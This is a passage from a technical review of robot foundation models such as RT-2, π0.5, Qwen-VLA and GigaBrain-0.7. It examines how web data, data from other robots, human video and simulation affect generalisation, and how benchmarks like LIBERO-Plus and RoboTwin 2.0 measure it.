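Chen, Hou and colleagues corrected one robot arm's mistakes with a few hundred well-chosen demonstrations, but nobody can record paired demonstrations for every kitchen a robot might enter. Developers of the largest robot models instead train on as many kinds of experience as they can collect, including recordings from other robots, first-person video of people, simulation and captioned images. They hope some of it will help a robot handle homes, objects and requests missing from its own recordings.

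*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) tested whether web data helps robots in new situations. It fine-tuned vision-language models on demonstrations that 13 robots had recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen, while still training them on captions and questions about images. In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 handled new objects better than earlier models trained on the same demonstrations. It also followed requests that did not appear in the demonstrations, such as placing an object on a particular number or picking up the smallest one. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it chose a rock as an improvised hammer.

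The largest RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, over 1,500 times as many as the earlier robot model RT-1, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of web data from that of size. Within the study, policies generalised better when web data was kept in training than when the same kind of model was trained on robot data alone, which is a cleaner comparison. RT-2 was still limited to the movements in its demonstrations, so it could put a can on an unfamiliar icon, but only by picking it up and placing it in ways it had already learned.

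### How to measure transfer

RT-2 improved in one respect but not in another, and a single score for "generalisation" would hide that difference. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, from February 2026, separates four levels of transfer. From lowest to highest, a robot can copy a movement joint by joint, reproduce the path of the hand, reproduce the result by a different path, or pursue a new goal because it understands how actions affect the world. Web data helps mostly at the higher levels. Copying joint movements is least likely to carry over to another robot, because the joints differ.

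The study recommends that benchmarks state which objects, tasks and robots belong to training and which to the test, and document any overlap with the pretraining data. It also recommends reporting success before any training on the new task, success after a few demonstrations, the gain from earlier training, and how much of the old skill survives. The gain can be written as

$$
G(n)=S_{\text{pre}}(n)-S_{\text{none}}(n)
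$$

where $S_{\text{pre}}(n)$ is the success rate of a pretrained robot after $n$ demonstrations of the new task, and $S_{\text{none}}(n)$ is the rate of the same robot without the pretraining. If 50 demonstrations on a new arm bring the first to 80% at putting the mug in the sink and the second to 50%, the gain is 30 points.

A gain on new tasks doesn't by itself show that pretraining helps specifically with new situations, because the pretrained robot may be better at everything. To find out, researchers also have to measure the gain on familiar tasks.

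### Unfamiliar homes, and what web data contributes

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence ran the best-known test in new surroundings, reported in *π0.5*. They had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots working in real homes. These recordings supplied 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, laboratory recordings, descriptions of household tasks, and captions and questions about web images. The robot then cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes.

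π0.5 can use such different sources because it divides each decision into two steps. With $o$ for the camera images and the robot's state, $\ell$ for the request, $s$ for a subtask written in words and $a$ for the movements, it computes

$$
\pi(a,s\mid o,\ell)=\pi(a\mid o,s)\;\pi(s\mid o,\ell)
$$

When asked to put the dishes in the sink, the model first writes "pick up the plate" and then chooses movements based on that phrase and the images. Web images and people's spoken instructions can improve its choice of subtask, and recordings from other robot arms can improve its movements.

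Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in homes absent from its training data, but with a familiar type of robot and ordinary chores such as wiping up a spill. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about new scenes than about new combinations of words. In the ablations, data from other robots improved performance in unseen homes, while web data mainly helped with unfamiliar objects, as it did for Driess and colleagues.

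Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also measured the effect of adding image-text data when training *Qwen-VLA*, a robot model from Alibaba's Qwen team. They trained once on robot data alone and once with captions, questions about images and object locations mixed in. With the added data, success rose from 51.1% to 56.0% on a set of simulated kitchen tasks for a humanoid and from 81.8% to 86.4% on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of two-armed tasks. It stayed about the same on LIBERO and SimplerEnv. The two benchmarks that improved have more varied objects and instructions, which fits the other ablations, but none of the four tested the model in surroundings kept out of training.

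Demonstrations on a real two-armed robot show the limit of such data more directly. The pretrained Qwen-VLA's robot data included no examples of handling a toy duck or sunglasses. When told to grasp the duck, the model reached for the right object but couldn't hold its irregular shape, although in another trial it caught the duck by the head. It also found the sunglasses but couldn't grip them because they were too thin and flat. Three years after RT-2, a model could still recognise an object from its name but fail to pick it up.

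### Pretraining on many robots

Two 2026 models, Qwen-VLA (May) and GigaBrain-0.7 (Ye and colleagues, August), were trained on much broader mixtures of data than RT-2 was.

| Training data | Qwen-VLA | GigaBrain-0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot manipulation recordings | 74.2% | 55.1% |
| People using handheld grippers | – | 22.1% |
| First-person video of people | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| Navigation | 7.5% | – |
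| The team's simulated data | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Recordings altered by a video generator | – | 11.1% |
| Images with text | 8.5% | 272 million samples, counted separately |

The Qwen-VLA figures are shares of the whole mixture, and its first row includes some public simulated data. The GigaBrain-0.7 figures are shares of 37,257 hours.

To test how much this pretraining helps, Wang and colleagues recorded new demonstrations on ALOHA, a two-armed robot, and fine-tuned two policies of the same design on them. One started from the pretrained Qwen-VLA and the other skipped that pretraining. They also fine-tuned π0.5. They then changed one thing at a time.

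| What was new | Qwen-VLA, pretrained | Same design, not pretrained | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 88.5% | 42.3% | 57.7% |
| Object | 76.9% | 30.8% | 61.5% |
| Position | 53.8% | 34.6% | 19.2% |
| Background or lighting | 80.8% | 30.8% | 26.9% |
| Instruction | 84.6% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Average | 76.9% | 36.2% | 41.5% |

All the scores are multiples of 1/26, so each condition probably had 26 trials and each average probably covers 130. If so, the average gain of 40.7 points is far too large to be chance, but the gain for new positions, 14 successes against 9, could be chance.

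On familiar tasks, the pretrained policy scored 83.6% and the other policy 48.5%. These averages include towel folding, which had no counterpart among the new conditions. Without it, the pretrained policy's lead on familiar tasks is 39.0 points, almost the same as under new conditions. Pretraining therefore made the robot better in general, with only modest signs of an extra advantage in new situations. Under new conditions, the pretrained policy kept 88% of its success rate on familiar tasks, and the other policy kept 75%.

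It is unclear from the experiment which part of the mixture produced the gain. Wang and colleagues describe the weaker policy as trained "from scratch", but it is unclear whether it still began with a web-trained backbone. The pretraining data also included ALOHA robots, so the robot was not new to the pretrained policy.

In a separate test, they pooled recordings of a WidowX arm and a simulated humanoid. A model trained on the WidowX arm alone scored 62.8% on that arm's tasks, and models trained on both robots scored 63.0% to 63.3%. On the humanoid's tasks, a model trained on the humanoid alone scored 53.4%, and models trained on both scored 52.1% to 53.2%. Pooling made little difference, but the test covered only two datasets, and the models had plenty of data for each robot they were tested on. The case for pooling is stronger when a robot has little data of its own, as with π0.5 in unseen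 homes.

Developers have several ways to make one model work with different robot bodies. OpenVLA predicts the gripper's movements and leaves the robot's own software to calculate the joint movements. GigaBrain-0.7 shares most of its action expert across robots but gives each type its own input and output layers. Qwen-VLA receives a sentence that names the robot, its arms and its control frequency. Even so, *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* found little evidence that robot models work on bodies absent from training. Since then, according to Kadam and Parsa, the developers of π0.7 have reported laundry folding on such a robot, and DreamZero has adapted to a new robot after 30 minutes of unstructured practice data.

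Results for GigaBrain-0.7 suggest that experience with a particular robot body still matters a lot. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned it and π0.5 on the same demonstrations of complex tasks, such as kneading play dough and clearing dishes. On AgileX arms, which many laboratories use, GigaBrain-0.7 averaged 84.9% and π0.5 76.6%. On the team's own humanoid, Maker H01, the scores were 74.1% and 45.2%. Maker H01 supplied 44% of the real-robot frames in GigaBrain-0.7's pretraining, while π0.5 had almost certainly never trained on it before fine-tuning. GigaBrain-0.7's larger lead on that robot may therefore come more from experience with the same body than from the variety of its pretraining data.

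Without any task-specific training, GigaBrain-0.7 could carry out some long tasks, but much less reliably outside its training distribution. With the AgileX arms, its average success was 63.3% on three familiar tasks and 26.7% on three unfamiliar ones. With Maker H01, it was 58.3% and 13.3%. The familiar and unfamiliar groups mostly contained different tasks, so some of the drop may reflect difficulty rather than novelty. Ye and colleagues typically ran 10 to 20 trials of each task. They found that performance dropped most when the object, the scene and the sequence of steps all changed at once.

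### Recordings of people, and movements without pictures

Recordings of people are cheaper than recordings of robots because nobody needs to operate a robot. Ye and colleagues tested two kinds. In one, people worked with a handheld gripper fitted with cameras, which gives views and movements close to a robot's. In the other, people wore a camera and used their own hands. Starting from 3,000 hours of robot data, they added the same amount of either kind, or both. Each kind improved performance on real robots, and using both helped most. The advantage remained after fine-tuning on specific tasks.

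This is the most direct evidence among these models that human recordings help. However, the experiment compared a larger dataset with a smaller one, and more robot data also improved performance. It shows that adding human data helps, but not whether an hour of it helps as much as an hour of robot data.

The GR00T series shows why comparing released models can't settle this question. NVIDIA added 20,000 hours of first-person human video in GR00T N1.7 and reports that it generalises better than N1.6, with otherwise comparable performance. But it also changed the backbone, halved the number of layers in the action expert and changed how movements are represented, so the improvement can't be attributed to the video alone.

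The variety of a robot's training data may matter more than the number of hours. Kadam and Parsa note that RT-1's ablations had already suggested this in 2022. DreamZero trained on only about 500 hours of robot data, chosen to avoid repetition, yet its developers report more than twice the task progress of leading vision-language-action models in unfamiliar tasks and surroundings. DreamZero started from a video generator, so its advantage may also come from what that model had learned from video.

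Simulation supplies another kind of experience, movements without images. Qwen-VLA is trained in four stages. First, the action expert learns to produce movements from an instruction and a description of the robot, while the backbone stays frozen. This stage uses about 7.2 million simulated recordings for six types of arm, which took little computation to make because the simulator drew no scenes. The whole model is then trained on the mixture with images, then on demonstrations of particular tasks, and finally by reinforcement learning in simulation.

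This adds a third result to the disagreement between Lin, Du and colleagues and Lin, Lyu and colleagues over training without images. On SimplerEnv, policies that skipped the image-free first stage scored 60.9%. Including it raised the score to 71.1% when about 20% of the movements were simulated and 80% were real, but lowered it to 51.0% when all were real. Extending the stage from 2,000 to 40,000 steps erased the gain. Training without images can evidently help, but the effect depends heavily on the recipe. The team chose its recipe by scores on the same benchmark, so the 10-point gain is probably somewhat inflated.

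### What robots learn from their own attempts

Qwen-VLA's final training stage is situated learning in the strict sense, because the policy learns from the results of its own actions. Wang and colleagues ran this stage only in SimplerEnv and then tested the model elsewhere.

| Test | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, where it practised | 70.8% | 73.7% |
| New tasks in the same simulator | 31.6% | 32.0% |
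| Moving objects, in another simulator | 25.7% | 26.6% |

Practice helped a little where it took place and hardly at all elsewhere, though it did no harm. Ye and colleagues saw much larger gains on four real tasks, such as threading a cable tie. GigaBrain-0.7 averaged 30% after learning from demonstrations, 57.5% after learning from its recorded attempts, and 100% after further practice with people correcting it. Because they tested it on the tasks it had practised, the result measures how well robots can master a task rather than how well they transfer the skill. SIMA 2 improved in landscapes where it had not practised, which is still better evidence that an agent's own experience can carry over, although those landscapes were in generated worlds.

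The new tasks in the second row test systematic generalisation. For instance, the training recordings showed a green block going onto a yellow one, and the test asked for the yellow block on the green. Qwen-VLA managed this in 22.9% of trials and π0.5 in 4.2%. Across six such tasks, Qwen-VLA averaged 32.0% and π0.5 averaged 12.6%. Qwen-VLA's broader training included more simulated tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its training mixture. Although Qwen-VLA scored 97.9% on standard LIBERO, it usually failed when familiar words appeared in a new arrangement.

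### Standard benchmarks with altered scenes

The standard LIBERO benchmark can no longer measure what diverse training adds. Kadam and Parsa report that SimVLA, a small model with no robot pretraining, scored 98.6% on it. The benchmark's test scenes closely resemble its training scenes. In LIBERO-PRO, an altered version, the scores of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% to zero when objects were moved slightly from their usual places.

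*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks and reports success for each.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All changes | 15.6% | 69.6% |

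OpenVLA-OFT starts from the same pretrained weights as OpenVLA and differs mainly in how it learns and outputs movements, so broader experience explains little of the 54-point gap between them.

The score for altered wording can also be misleading, because OpenVLA-OFT can complete most ordinary LIBERO tasks with the instruction blanked out, and new wording can't affect a policy that ignores its instruction. Consistent with this, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% with altered wording on the Object set, where the scene is enough to identify the task, but 53.2% on the Goal set, where the policy needs the instruction to identify it.

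Scores on LIBERO-Plus had risen considerably by October 2026. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a world-action model of the same name, 2.1 points ahead of π0.5, the strongest competitor. The model scored 96.2% with altered starting poses and 91.2% with altered wording, but it was still weak when the viewpoint changed or the scene was heavily rearranged. It did not have the large-scale robot pretraining that several competitors had, so robustness to these particular changes doesn't require a large mixture of robot data.

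A lead of 2.1 points is small enough for the test procedure to matter. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested each policy once on each of 1,506 tasks, a 15% sample of LIBERO-Plus. At a success rate near 87%, chance alone would move such a score by up to about 1.7 points either way. The study reduces this problem by giving every policy the same tasks and counting those that only one policy solved. On tasks with an altered camera, for example, one version of its method succeeded 71 times where its baseline failed, and failed nine times where the baseline succeeded.

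RoboTwin 2.0 is a similar test, with an Easy setting and a Hard one that randomises features such as lighting and clutter. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned GigaBrain-0.7 on 50 clean demonstrations per task. It scored 66.8% on Easy and 67.9% on Hard, while π0.5 fell from 70.7% to 46.0%. Diverse pretraining may partly explain the difference, but Ye and colleagues list RoboTwin 2.0 among the sources of their simulated pretraining data, so GigaBrain-0.7 may already have trained on scenes like those in the test.

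Wang and colleagues report 76.8% for π0.5 on the same Hard setting, 31 points higher than Ye and colleagues' figure. The gap probably reflects differences in fine-tuning, and it is larger than most of the gains that developers attribute to their data. RoboArena avoids part of this problem on real robots. Seven institutions with the same type of robot compare two policies at a time without knowing which is which, and they have collected more than 600 comparisons. This ranks finished models more fairly, but it can't show whether a winner did better because of training on web images, data from other robots or human video.
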